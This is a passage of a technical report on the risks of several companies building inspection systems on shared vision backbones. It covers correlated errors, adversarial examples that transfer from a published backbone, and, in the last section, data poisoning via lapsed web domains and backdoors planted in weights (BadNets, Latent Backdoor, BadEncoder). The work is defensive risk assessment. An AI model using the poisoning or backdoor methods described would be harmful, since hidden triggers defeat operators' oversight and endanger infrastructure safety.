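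If 100 systems each fail in 1 per cent of weeks and their failures are independent, ten or more will almost never fail in the same week. If one shared cause accounts for every failure, all 100 fail together in 1 per cent of weeks.

In both middle rows, any two systems have an error correlation of about 0.3. Yet weeks with ten or more failures are eleven times as common in one row as in the other, and only one row has weeks when every system fails. Even accurately measured pairwise correlations therefore don't determine how large a joint failure could be, which depends on the trigger. A faulty library update that everyone installs at once would resemble the 30 per cent row. Winter weather would be more like the row with bad weeks, since it makes each system less reliable without disabling all of them.

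A good safety record is also weaker evidence that systems fail independently than it looks. In the 30 per cent row, there is an 86 per cent chance that the cause that disables all 100 systems will not occur in a given year. An industry association that collected a year of reports would most likely see only scattered, unrelated failures, and might conclude that its members' systems fail independently.

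### Correlations between tasks and between pictures

The experiment that seems closest to the problem comes from Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), who work for the insurance companies Munich RE and Hartford Steam Boiler. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, they adapted eight pretrained image models, two each of the ResNet, VGG, DenseNet and MobileNet designs, to each of four datasets. The datasets cover everyday objects, satellite images, handwritten digits and clothing. They call this fine-tuning, but they trained only a small added layer and left the backbones frozen. They trained each system on 2,000 images and tested it on 500.

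The researchers had eight average error rates for each dataset, one per backbone. Backbones with higher error rates on one dataset tended to have higher rates on the others. For example, the VGG backbones had lower error rates than the ResNet ones on all four datasets. The researchers computed correlations between the datasets' error rates and concluded that errors in a foundation model propagate downstream.

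Li and colleagues' correlations show that a backbone that is weak on one task tends to be weak on others, which helps in choosing a backbone. They can't be used as ρ in the joint-failure formula, because they don't show whether deployed systems fail at the same time. Suppose three backbones have error rates of 5, 10 and 15 per cent on insulators, and 4, 8 and 12 per cent on track. The correlation across backbones is 1, but if the grid company and the railway both choose the middle one, these figures don't show whether their errors will occur in the same week.

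Their result probably has only a small bearing on joint failure. An assessor might know that two companies share a backbone but not which one. If half the candidates give both companies an error probability of 5 per cent, the other half give both 15 per cent, and errors are otherwise independent, the chance that both err is (0.05² + 0.15²)/2 = 0.0125, compared with 0.01 if each company had picked its backbone separately. This corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.03, even though one group of backbones has three times the error rate of the other. The correlation disappears once the assessor learns which backbone the companies share. The effect matters more to an insurer of hundreds of such systems, since a poor backbone would raise all their error rates together.

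The correlations themselves also call for caution, because the eight backbones form four closely related pairs and so amount to fewer than eight independent observations. Li and colleagues also chose not to optimise accuracy, partly to have more errors to study, so the backbones might rank differently in well-tuned systems.

A separate experiment compared errors picture by picture, on the everyday objects. Two small convolutional networks, the older type of image network to which ResNet belongs, tended to get the same pictures wrong. Their errors overlapped much less with those of other kinds of model. All the models had learned from the same dataset, and none was pretrained. For images, the study therefore has picture-by-picture results on shared training data and similar designs, but only averages on shared backbones.

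### What research on monoculture adds

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem, often cited in discussions of shared models, concerns two firms that each want to hire one candidate and choose in a random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the runner-up from the same ranking the first firm used. If the second firm instead ranks the candidates afresh, its ranking adds new information about those who remain. Under two conditions on how the rankings err, there is a level of algorithm accuracy at which each firm gains by adopting the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet both would do better if neither adopted it.

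The theorem gives no value of ρ or β for two companies that inspect different things. Its closest parallel in a factory is a second inspection of the same part, which adds less if it uses the same backbone as the first. (Whether voting between different models helps is a question of design.)

Even for hiring, theorists disagree about how much monoculture matters. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in one kind of hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that the same people lose out everywhere. They also object to quick analogies with crops, where planting a single species raises the risk of total failure. Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 theorem, so he is unlikely to be dismissing the subject.

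Bommasani and colleagues measured joint failure directly, as a ratio:

H = P(all systems fail) / (product of their separate failure rates)

H is 1 for independent systems. For two systems with equal p, it is 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p, so a ρ of 0.3 gives an H of about 31 when p is 1 per cent but only 3.7 when p is 10 per cent. An H from a study of inaccurate models is therefore a poor estimate for accurate ones, and vice versa.

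Their vision experiments with CLIP gave mixed results. In their language experiments, systems adapted with BitFit failed together about as often as fully fine-tuned ones, even though BitFit leaves 99.92 per cent of the pretrained weights unchanged and so might be expected to give a rate close to that of systems with a frozen model. The "frozen" and "fine-tuned" entries in an inventory are therefore only a rough guide to ρ, and the percentage of weights that two systems share may be a worse one.

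Shared training data had a more consistent effect. Bommasani and colleagues trained models for several prediction tasks on German credit records and US census records. They trained the models either all on the same records or each on its own sample from the same source. Error rates were nearly identical in the two setups, but models trained on the same records generally failed together more often. An operator who compares only accuracy figures could not detect this difference.

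*Monoculture Robust Learning* explains why retraining cannot always fix this. If a model gets a case wrong because of chance in the training run, such as its random starting weights, another run may get it right. But every run is likely to fail on a case if the training data contains nothing like it. If one picture in 1,000 shows a particular kind of crack, a random sample of 1,000 pictures has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example, and a sample of 5,000 has a chance below 1 per cent. The paper concerns models with a shared training set, but a gap in a backbone's pretraining data could plausibly have the same effect on companies that train separate heads, unless their own pictures fill it.

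### Newer measurements

The largest recent study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compares more than 350 language models. It finds that, on one public leaderboard, when two models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. This figure leaves out how often both models are wrong, so it is not ρ either. The measure would be useless for a system that answers only "cracked" or "sound", because two wrong answers would always agree.

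In the largest dataset in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, sharing a developer and sharing an architecture were each associated with roughly 7 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers. The paper also reports that more accurate models agree more in their errors, even when their developers and architectures differ. The study did not test vision models, but if they behave the same way, buying from two suppliers would give less independence than it appears to.

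Among newer studies of models that process images, *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) comes closest to comparing shared blind spots. It covers six models that answer questions about pictures and scores how much each answer depends on the picture, for example by blurring part of it. The scores had an average correlation of 0.51 between models from the same family, such as two versions of Qwen, and 0.37 between models from different families. This difference is modest, and it nearly vanished on one of the three test sets. The correlations are between sensitivity scores, not errors, but in the pairs of models examined most closely, joint errors were most common on pictures that both models tended to ignore.

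*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) sorted the mistakes of over 900 models into types. A model's accuracy largely predicted what share of its mistakes belonged to each type, whatever its architecture or pretraining data. Similar kinds of mistake are therefore poor evidence that two systems share a backbone, and they don't show that the systems fail on the same pictures.

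In the draft *Generative AI Governance*, Krishnan, Parasurama and colleagues study the situation most relevant here, in which several organisations adapt one model with their own data. They adapted a separate copy of the language model LLaMA-2 for each of eight US firms, using job applications to that firm. About 25,000 people had applied for similar jobs at more than one of the firms, so the researchers could check whether the same people were wrongly rejected repeatedly. Their preliminary finding is that the adapted models shared such errors to a significant degree, while simpler models of similar accuracy did not. This is some evidence that a common starting model matters even when the later training data differs. But the study used a language model, not a vision model, and the eight firms, unlike the grid company and the factory, were judging some of the same cases.

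Large field studies are possible when a supplier's records are available. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4 million applications that one vendor's algorithms had screened for many employers. A similar study of inspection systems would need records of missed faults from a supplier or several operators, and those records seldom become public.

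### What an operator can measure on its own images

With so little published evidence, a company will learn more from its own pictures than from anyone else's ρ. If it has two systems that do the same job, or can train a second one for the test, it should run both on the same labelled pictures and record, for each picture, whether each system was right. Two separate accuracy figures are not enough, because they don't show which errors overlap. Suppose the factory tests 10,000 pictures of metal parts:

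| | System B right | System B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System A right | 9,830 | 70 |
| System A wrong | 70 | 30 |

Each system is wrong on 100 of 10,000 pictures, so p = 0.01. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about one picture. Both are wrong on 30, so the correlation between their errors is ρ = (0.003 − 0.0001)/0.0099, or about 0.29.

The uncertainty in this figure depends mostly on the number of errors, not the number of pictures. Klein and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which draws as many pictures as the test set contains, at random and with repeats, and then recalculates the measure. After about a thousand rounds, the middle 95 per cent of the results form an interval. For the table above, it would run from roughly 0.21 to 0.38. With only 1,000 pictures, ten errors per system and three in common, it would run from near zero to above 0.5. The bootstrap also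 tends to give values that are too low when errors are very rare, and ρ is undefined if neither system makes any.

A positive ρ does not yet implicate the backbone, because some pictures are hard for any system. Glare or a dirty lens can produce joint errors in models that have nothing in common. The factory therefore needs a comparison:

1. Split the labelled training pictures into two halves, so that the systems don't share training data.
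2. Train one head on each half, both with the shared backbone, and measure ρ between the two systems.
3. Replace the backbone in one of them with an unrelated one of similar accuracy, and measure ρ again.
4. Repeat with several random splits and compare the averages.

The difference between the two averages is a reasonable estimate of how much the shared backbone contributes to coinciding failures. The replacement backbone should have different pretraining data as well as different weights. This procedure combines the separate-data experiments of Bommasani and colleagues with an ordinary control, and it has no published results for industrial images.

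Since normal pictures yield few errors, the factory may also want to alter some, for example by adding blur or noise. It should report ρ separately for altered and normal pictures, because the two can differ widely. Altered pictures can also help it decide what to test physically, which costs much more. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, tested 44 classifiers on digitally corrupted pictures and on photographs of the same pictures shown on a screen or printed. They ranked the pictures by the average probability a classifier assigned to the right answer across the corrupted versions. Physically testing only the 20 per cent with the lowest averages found 67 per cent of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45 per cent under mild print conditions. Choosing the 20 per cent by the classifier's confidence on the uncorrupted pictures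 instead found 58 and 36 per cent. The method would miss many failures, but a factory with time to photograph only 200 parts under new lighting could use it to choose them.

The grid company and the railway can't use the two-by-two table, since no picture goes to both, but they can compare failure rates by condition. Bommasani and colleagues used a group version of their ratio when systems had no individual cases in common. It multiplies the systems' failure rates within each group, averages the products according to group size, and divides that average by the product of the overall rates. For inspection, the groups could be snow, dusk, rain and clear daylight. Suppose each system errs on 1 per cent of its pictures overall, and 5 per cent of its pictures are snowy. If each errs on 10 per cent of its snowy pictures, it errs on about 0.53 per cent of the rest. The average product is 0.05 ×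 0.1² + 0.95 × 0.0053², or about 0.00053, which is more than five times the 0.0001 expected from the overall rates.

This method needs only a table of error rates by condition, which two companies can exchange without revealing any images. It will tend to understate the dependence because it misses shared failures unrelated to the chosen groups. In experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, measuring by group usually gave much lower values than measuring by individual case.

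The companies should also compare the dates on which each condition occurs, because the ratio is the same whether or not those dates coincide. The ratio in the example corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.04 per picture. But if snow covers the power lines and the track in the same week, both systems' error rates will rise to 10 per cent, and both companies will miss far more faults than usual that week.

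## Testing whether one altered image misleads many systems

The error correlations discussed so far are for ordinary pictures, not adversarial examples, which are pictures an attacker has altered to mislead a model. An adversarial example transfers if it was made with one model, such as a downloaded backbone, and also misleads another.

### Why one shift in the features can mislead many heads

In the earlier notation, a system computes h(x) = f(g(x)), where g is the backbone and f is the head. The attacker looks for a picture x′ that resembles x but whose features g(x′) are far from g(x). In most of the studies below, each colour value can change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change people rarely notice. The search uses only g, so the attacker doesn't need to know the head or even the task.

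The head then computes its output from the wrong features. Suppose a simple head scores a picture as w · g(x) and reports a crack if the score is above zero. The alteration changes the score by w · (g(x′) − g(x)). A large shift in the features will often move the score across zero, but a shift at right angles to w leaves it unchanged. Each head has its own w, so the same altered picture can mislead one system and not another.

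Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attached two heads to one frozen DINOv2 backbone, one to classify images and the other to label every pixel. An attack on the features alone cut classification accuracy from 96.3 to 0.1 per cent and the pixel-labelling score from 81.4 to 11.6. An attack aimed at the pixel-labelling head cut that head's score to 9.2 but left classification accuracy at 40.6 per cent.

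*Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how much an attacker gains from knowing the task. It reports attacks on detectors of AI-generated pictures, which give a yes-or-no answer much as an inspection model does. Altering pictures to shift their features in a frozen CLIP backbone misled the detector on 50 per cent of those it had previously got right. When the attacker also trained a stand-in head for the same task, the figure rose to 100 per cent. A stand-in trained on 200 of the detector's own training pictures was nearly as good, and one trained on different pictures, without knowledge of the detector's training procedure, reached 70 per cent. Keeping the head secret therefore gives an operator little protection if an attacker can guess what the system does.

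A single altered image can mislead several systems only if they all receive it, for example when a drone runs several heads on one backbone. The grid company, the railway and the factory have no images in common, so an attacker would have to alter each company's images separately, using the same downloaded backbone each time.

### Attacks on models that share a backbone

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*. They trained 352 classifiers from 21 pretrained backbones on four datasets, two of small everyday pictures and two more specialised ones of pet breeds and flower species. They froze the backbone in some classifiers and fully fine-tuned the others. They then attacked each classifier with pictures they had altered using other models that had the same backbone but differed in their training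 data, tuning method or number of added layers. This gave about 20,000 comparisons.

Attacks made with sister models were nearly as effective as attacks with full access when the target had a frozen backbone, but far less effective when the target was fully fine-tuned, almost regardless of what else the attacker knew. They were also weaker on the pet and flower images than on the everyday ones, which is mildly encouraging for companies that photograph insulators or castings. Not knowing the target's training data weakened the attacks somewhat, but the number of added layers hardly mattered.

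Arakelyan and colleagues also attacked the backbone directly, without a sister model, and this worked better than almost all the sister attacks. They then compared an attacker who had only the published backbone with one who knew every detail of the target's training except the resulting weights, and so could train a near-copy. The attacker with only the backbone did about as well or slightly better. However, this result comes from a single backbone, a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels by a method called SwAV.

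Their claim that backbone attacks beat strong "black-box" attacks deserves less weight. A black-box attacker sees only the target's answers and has to learn from repeated queries. The researchers allowed ten queries per picture, but they note that such methods need between 1,000 and 100,000. The result therefore shows little about how a backbone attack compares with a black-box attack that is allowed enough queries.

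The measure of transfer also counts every wrong answer, including those the model would have given without the attack. A classifier that misreads 30 per cent of unaltered pictures could therefore score about 30 per cent without any attack. Average transfer rates per backbone ranged from 48 to 90 per cent on the simpler everyday dataset and from 25 to 50 per cent on flowers. Backbones pretrained to colour in black-and-white photographs had the highest rates on the everyday pictures, but this old method may simply produce poor classifiers.

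Studies disagree about whether full fine-tuning protects a system from an attack on the original backbone. Arakelyan and colleagues report that the direct attack stayed effective whatever the tuning method. Pulfer and colleagues found that full fine-tuning did protect models built on DINOv2, MAE and MSN, three backbones pretrained without labels. They used the published backbone to alter images, then measured how many the adapted models still classified correctly.

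| Backbone | Frozen | LoRA | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that uses less computing power because it trains a small number of weights added inside the backbone and leaves the published weights unchanged. It gave almost no protection against the attacks, while full fine-tuning stopped most of them.

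The amount of training data may explain part of the disagreement. Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, which has over a million pictures, while Arakelyan and colleagues' largest datasets have 50,000 training pictures each. More training probably moves the weights further from the published ones. If so, a company that fine-tunes on a few hundred pictures of defects may get much less protection than the last column suggests. Neither study tested this directly, so each operator would have to measure it.

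### CLIP, DINO and object detectors

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier and more varied test on CLIP in *As Firm As Their Foundations*. They used one method, and only public CLIP backbones, to attack more than 20 downstream models in four tasks: pixel labelling, object detection, captioning and answering questions about pictures. The six object detectors kept on average 29 per cent of their normal score on types of object they had seen in training, and 14 per cent on types they had not. The question-answering models suffered least and kept about 67 per cent, perhaps because they can often guess an answer from the wording of the question.

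The attacker did not need the exact CLIP file. Pictures altered with a CLIP backbone of a different design harmed two of the pixel-labelling models slightly more than pictures altered with one of the same design. Backbones trained on labelled photographs were much less useful to the attacker, even when they had the same architecture as a CLIP backbone. An attack on one company's CLIP model could therefore also work against a company that uses a different CLIP model. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) later used a different attack on CLIP and related backbones to disrupt a similar range of tasks, as well as depth estimation.

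Altered images seem to transfer less reliably between backbones that learn from pictures alone. Pulfer and colleagues tested 18 of these backbones and found moderate transfer between some pairs, with no clear pattern. Transfer was more likely between different sizes of model from the same family, but still inconsistent. In the example inventory, the substation and level-crossing cameras use small and medium DINOv3 models, so one altered image could mislead both systems.

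The evidence on how well DINOv2 resists attack is mixed. In tests by Musso and colleagues, an attacker with full access misled a detector built on DINOv2 on 62 per cent of pictures, against 100 per cent for CLIP. Attacks made with other backbones misled it on only 8 to 10 per cent. Musso and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's training gives it more stable features. But their attack adjusted each picture 14 times, while the attack that reduced DINOv2's accuracy to nearly zero adjusted each picture 50 times. The tasks also differed. DINOv2 may therefore be harder to attack in some uses, or the weaker attack may have stopped too early.

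Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, attacked a system much more like those used in factories. It works like PatchCore, but with a frozen DINOv2 backbone and only a few pictures of good products. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty product gets a higher defect score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. On a standard set of industrial pictures, with four good examples per product, the attack lowered AUROC from 97.5 to 25.8 per cent, so good products usually scored as more defective than faulty ones.

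Khan and Krawczyk assumed the attacker had access to the backbone and the scoring method, and their attack used the known position of each defect. The result shows how badly such a system can fail in the worst case, but it doesn't measure how often a less informed attacker would succeed.

Published attacks on DINOv3 are hard to find. Siméoni and colleagues report that it resisted ordinary image corruption better than the other backbones they tested, but this is weak evidence about deliberate attacks, because DINOv2 also copes well with blur and compression. There is also little evidence on the detectors that inspection teams commonly retrain. The six detectors in the CLIP study depend heavily on CLIP because they find objects that a user names in words. A YOLO detector retrained on rail fastenings works differently and needs separate testing.

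### From image files to real scenes

All these attacks on shared backbones changed digital image files. To do the same to an inspection system, an attacker has to reach the images between the camera and the model, by breaking into the network, the storage or a contractor's upload. Someone with that access could also replace the whole picture with an old one of an undamaged insulator. A subtle alteration is useful mainly when a person or another program also checks the pictures and would detect a replacement.

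Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that their small digital alterations do not withstand resizing or flipping, and most systems resize pictures before analysing them. Resizing is not a dependable defence, though, because Hu and colleagues found that varying the picture size while making their alterations made the attack considerably stronger.

An attacker without access to the image files has to change the object or the light falling on it. Printers and projectors cannot reproduce an exact change of a few brightness levels, and shadows and camera noise can change pixel values by as much. A pixel that covers 1 millimetre of an insulator at 5 metres covers 4 millimetres at 20 metres, so distance also blurs away any finer pattern. A projector needs no contact with the object, but daylight easily washes out its image.

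Physical attacks therefore tend to use patterns that people can see. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They had full access to the classifier they were attacking, a small road-sign network. It misread the stop sign as a sign they had chosen in advance in 84.8 per cent of the video frames they filmed from a moving car. The experiment shows that a physical pattern can still mislead a classifier as distance and angle change. It does not show that a pattern designed on a public backbone could mislead several operators' systems.

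Industrial evidence is weaker still. Khan and Krawczyk leave physical changes to future work, and Wei and colleagues photographed printed and on-screen pictures with ordinary corruptions rather than deliberate attacks. Indoors, a factory's fixed lighting and camera distance remove much of the variation that would spoil a printed pattern, but an attacker would still need access to the factory or a supplier to get the pattern onto the parts.

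A coordinated physical attack on several companies is therefore more speculative than a coordinated digital one.

### Fog, glare and sensor noise

Weather and worn cameras can mislead systems without an attacker. Researchers usually test for this by adding artificial corruption to ordinary pictures. *DARN* (2025), a paper on adapting a frozen backbone for satellite images, uses a standard set of 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, covering noise, blur, weather and digital faults.

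For a frozen DINOv2 model, Pulfer and colleagues measured how far several simple changes lowered its scores.

| Change to the picture | Classification | Pixel labelling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Blur | 94.5 | 80.3 |
| Brightness doubled | 95.3 | 81.2 |
| Strong JPEG compression | 95.8 | 81.2 |
| Shrunk to 98 × 98 pixels | 88.5 | 61.3 |
| Deliberate attack on that task | 0.0 | 11.8 |

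Blur and extra brightness did little harm, but they are imperfect substitutes for fog and glare. Fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and glare can erase part of a picture. Lower resolution did much more damage, especially to the task that required locating things precisely. An inspection drone that flies too high could cause a similar loss of resolution.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 models on a wider mix of visible changes, including standard corruptions, colour shifts, geometric patterns laid over the picture, and drawings in place of photographs. The attack success rate, meaning the share of previously correct answers that became wrong, was close to 50 per cent for ResNet-50 and 10.3 per cent for the largest DINOv2 model. A YOLO11 classifier was also among the more easily misled.

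Larger models were harder to mislead. After accounting for the amount of training data, each tenfold increase in the number of weights was associated with a fall of about 12.5 percentage points in the attack success rate. A tenfold increase in data was associated with a fall of only about half a point. Cameras and drones often run the smallest model in a family, so a supplier's robustness figure for the largest DINOv2 model is a poor guide to the robustness of the small one inside a trackside camera.

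Zimmerli and colleagues asked six volunteers to identify pictures with geometric patterns laid over them. Even at the hardest level, the volunteers got over 93 per cent right on average, compared with about 87 per cent for the best models. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a human reviewer could catch some of the errors that several models share.

These experiments show which image changes are worth testing, but none measured whether two systems built on the same backbone fail on the same foggy day. To check that, the operator can compare error rates by condition, as described in the previous section. An average over all corruptions is not enough, since a model that handles compression well may still fail in fog.

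### A test for an operator's own systems

An operator can test for these weaknesses with its own pictures and a copy of each model, kept apart from the working system. The test takes five steps:

1. Take the exact backbone files from the inventory. Add a close relative of each, such as another size from the same family, and an unrelated backbone of similar accuracy as a control.
2. Choose labelled pictures that the system already reads correctly, with enough faulty items among them to count missed faults separately from false alarms.
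3. Apply natural changes first, at several strengths. Include real pictures taken in fog, in glare and with an ageing camera if the company has any.
4. Have a security tester apply deliberate changes made with the published backbone, the relative, the control and the system's own weights. Add random noise of the same size as a baseline.
5. Repeat the test on a frozen and a fully fine-tuned version trained on the same pictures.

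The attack success rate should count only images that the system got right before they were altered. The tester should also run the attack for longer to see whether it succeeds more often, because an attack that stops too early makes a model look safer than it is.

Suppose the railway and the grid company test the two systems that started from file A, each on its own pictures, and get these invented results:

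| What the altered pictures were made with | Railway: track (frozen) | Grid: insulators (fully fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2% | 2% |
| An unrelated backbone | 8% | 6% |
| File A, as published | 60% | 10% |
| The system's own weights | 95% | 90% |

Random noise does little damage, so neither system is fragile in general. The track system has a serious inherited weakness, because image changes made with file A mislead it far more often than changes made with an unrelated backbone. The factory's metal-parts system uses the same frozen backbone and probably shares this weakness, but it needs its own test because its head is different.

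Fine-tuning has protected the insulator system from an attacker who has only file A. But the last row shows that anyone who obtains the system's weights can still mislead it easily, so the grid company has to keep them secret. If it shared the weights with a contractor or published them, the 10 per cent figure would no longer describe its risk. The company should also compare the system with a frozen version, as step 5 requires, to see how much of the difference comes from fine-tuning and how much from the pictures.

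If the unrelated backbone had done as much harm as file A, the weakness would extend beyond file A, and replacing that file might not help. The companies would then need another safeguard, such as a second sensor.

With 300 altered pictures and a success rate of 30 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. If none of the 300 misleads the system, the true rate for that kind of attack could still be about 1 per cent. The test does not check for triggers planted during training, so a low success rate does not rule them out.

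If someone could reach the objects being photographed, the company should print the most damaging patterns at real size and photograph them with the camera used in operation, from several distances and angles and in different light. A pattern that fails in every photograph is a lower priority than one that works in even one, but it could still be used by anyone who can alter the image files.

### What adversarial training gains and costs

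The main defence is adversarial training, which teaches a model the right answers for altered pictures. Ordinary training chooses weights that keep the average error low. Adversarial training looks for the worst permitted change δ to each picture and keeps the error low on that:

minimise the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of error(h(x + δ), y) ]

Here y is the correct answer and ε is the largest change allowed to any colour value. Khan and Krawczyk compared PatchGuard, an inspection method trained in this way, with frozen DINOv2 on three sets of industrial pictures. They also tested their own defence, which leaves the backbone frozen, analyses several slightly shifted copies of each picture and then corrects the features. Each entry gives AUROC on unaltered pictures and then on attacked ones.

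| Method | MVTec-AD | VisA | MPDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2, no defence | 97.5 / 25.8 | 91.2 / 24.9 | 78.7 / 32.1 |
| PatchGuard | 92.7 / 68.3 | 90.8 / 75.8 | 85.8 / 70.6 |
| Frozen DINOv2 with added defence | 97.7 / 76.2 | 89.5 / 61.8 | 76.3 / 59.4 |

PatchGuard is far more accurate than undefended DINOv2 under attack. On unaltered pictures, it is about 5 points worse on one dataset, level on another and better on the third. Adversarial training is not the only cause of these differences, since PatchGuard also has a different backbone and was trained on all the available good pictures instead of four per product. COBRA, another adversarially trained method, lost more accuracy, scoring only 75.2 on unaltered pictures from VisA and 73.8 under attack, even though the attacker could change each colour value by only a quarter as much.

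The added defence for DINOv2 appeals to operators who want to keep a frozen backbone. But its score on attacked MVTec-AD pictures fell from 76.2 to 67.1 when Khan and Krawczyk let the attacker take the defence into account. An operator should ask for results from this kind of test before buying any defence, because an attacker who studies the system will adapt to it.

Adversarial training protects mainly against the changes it covers. Zimmerli and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on pictures overlaid with coloured geometric patterns. The protection extended to patterns with new shapes and at new angles, but not to new colours. A railway that trains its model on images with printed black and white patches may gain little protection against coloured ones.

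It also takes much more computation. If finding the worst change takes ten passes through the network, each training step needs about eleven times the usual amount. The company has to repeat the work whenever it adopts a new version of the backbone.

Adversarial training is hardest to apply to frozen backbones, which the experiments above suggest need it most. *Dithering Defense* (2026) gives the example of a frozen image encoder inside a larger model that also handles text, where adversarial training would mean retraining the whole model. Training only the head on altered pictures won't help if the backbone produces exactly the same features for an altered picture of a cracked part as for a picture of a sound one, because no head can then tell them apart. The operator then has to change the backbone, correct the features before they reach the head, or check the part in some other way.

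## Judging the danger from poisoned data and backdoors

An adversarial example exploits a weakness that a model has by accident. An attacker who can influence the model before its release can plant a weakness deliberately, such as a backdoor. Ordinary accuracy tests rarely reveal a backdoor, because ordinary pictures don't contain the trigger, the pattern that activates it.

An attacker could plant a backdoor in a shared vision model through its training pictures, its weights or its architecture.

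| Point of entry | Access the attacker needs | Who receives the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining pictures | Control of some of the web pages that a dataset lists | Users of any model that somebody later pretrains on those pages |
| Weights | A copy of the model, and a way to get people to download the altered file | Everyone who builds on that file |
| Architecture | A way to change the code or file that defines the network | Everyone who runs that definition |

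### Poisoned web images

Data poisoning means planting or altering training data to change what a model learns. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker can look up which pages a web dataset uses. Poisoning such datasets had seemed hard because it appeared to require guessing which pages the collectors would visit. Large collections of captioned pictures, such as LAION-400M, are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If the owner of a listed site lets its domain name lapse, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the same addresses.

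At 2023 prices, someone could have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year. The buyer could not change the captions, but Carlini and colleagues found that an attack can work by altering the pictures alone. They altered 1,000 pictures in their own copy of the dataset and trained a CLIP model on it. The attack had a 60 per cent success rate at making the model misread a picture they had chosen.

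This result is less alarming for inspection systems than the price suggests, because the attack changes the answer for one picture known in advance, and an attacker can't have drone photographs that haven't been taken yet. A backdoor that works on any picture containing the trigger is more useful to an attacker. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, planted one using unlabelled pictures. Some pretraining methods train a model to give two crops of the same picture similar features, so pictures that contain both the trigger and a certain object train it to link the two. The attacker needs some pictures of that kind of object but doesn't have to know the network's design or the training method.

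Chen and colleagues allow the attacker to supply up to 0.5 per cent of the training pictures, which is about 6,400 pictures for ImageNet but 2 million for LAION-400M. This is an upper limit, and they note that an earlier attack succeeded in extreme cases with a millionth of the data. They also found a defence that cancelled their attack by breaking the link between trigger and object, but it has to be applied during pretraining, so an operator who downloads a finished backbone can't use it.

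Poisoning also has to happen before pretraining. If the three companies in the example already have file A, buying a domain now cannot affect it. The domain attack also needs a public list of addresses, so it threatens LAION's reproductions of CLIP more than OpenAI's original, whose training set is secret. People still download pictures from the public lists. Carlini and colleagues bought lapsed domains from ten datasets, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

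One defence is to publish a hash of every picture with the list, so that downloaders can reject any picture that has changed. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after the researchers contacted their maintainers. But website owners often resize or recompress pictures for innocent reasons, and a hash check rejects those pictures too. It would reject about 175 million of LAION-400M's roughly 400 million pictures, because they had changed within months of the dataset's release.

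### Altered weights

Changing the weights gives an attacker more control. Security research on neural networks dealt mainly with adversarial examples when Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, examined the risk of paying somebody else to train a model. Acting as a dishonest trainer, they produced a detector of US road signs that misread stop signs with a small sticker on them as speed-limit signs. The attack worked on more than 90 per cent of stop signs with each of three stickers, while average accuracy on unmarked signs stayed within 3 percentage points of normal. It also worked on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it.

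They then adapted a backdoored model to Swedish signs by retraining only its last layers. The sticker lowered the adapted model's accuracy from 74.9 to 61.6 per cent, compared with a fall from 72.7 to 70.2 per cent for a model without the backdoor. So the backdoor survived, but it caused various errors instead of the one the attacker chose.

*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) presents Latent Backdoor, an attack that links the trigger to features inside the network, so the published model doesn't need to include the attacker's target answer. For example, an attacker could give a face-recognition model a trigger for a person it has never learned to recognise. The backdoor starts working when a company adds that person and trains the model on ordinary photographs. Every model built this way from the infected one inherits the backdoor, as long as the important layers stay frozen.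 The attacker can encourage this by using the model's instructions to recommend which layers to freeze.

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, applied a similar idea to backbones pretrained without hand-made labels, including CLIP. Let g be the backbone, as before, r a picture of a sound insulator and t the trigger. The attacker changes g so that any picture x with the trigger has nearly the same features as r:

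g(x + t) ≈ g(r)

A head that correctly classifies r as "sound" will then probably classify a cracked insulator with the trigger as "sound" too. The attacker doesn't need to see the head or the pictures the company trains it on. The attack also keeps the features of ordinary pictures close to their original values, and in most tests it reduced accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. In one test, the trigger worked on 99 per cent of pictures in a road-sign system whose backbone had been pretrained on small pictures of animals and vehicles.

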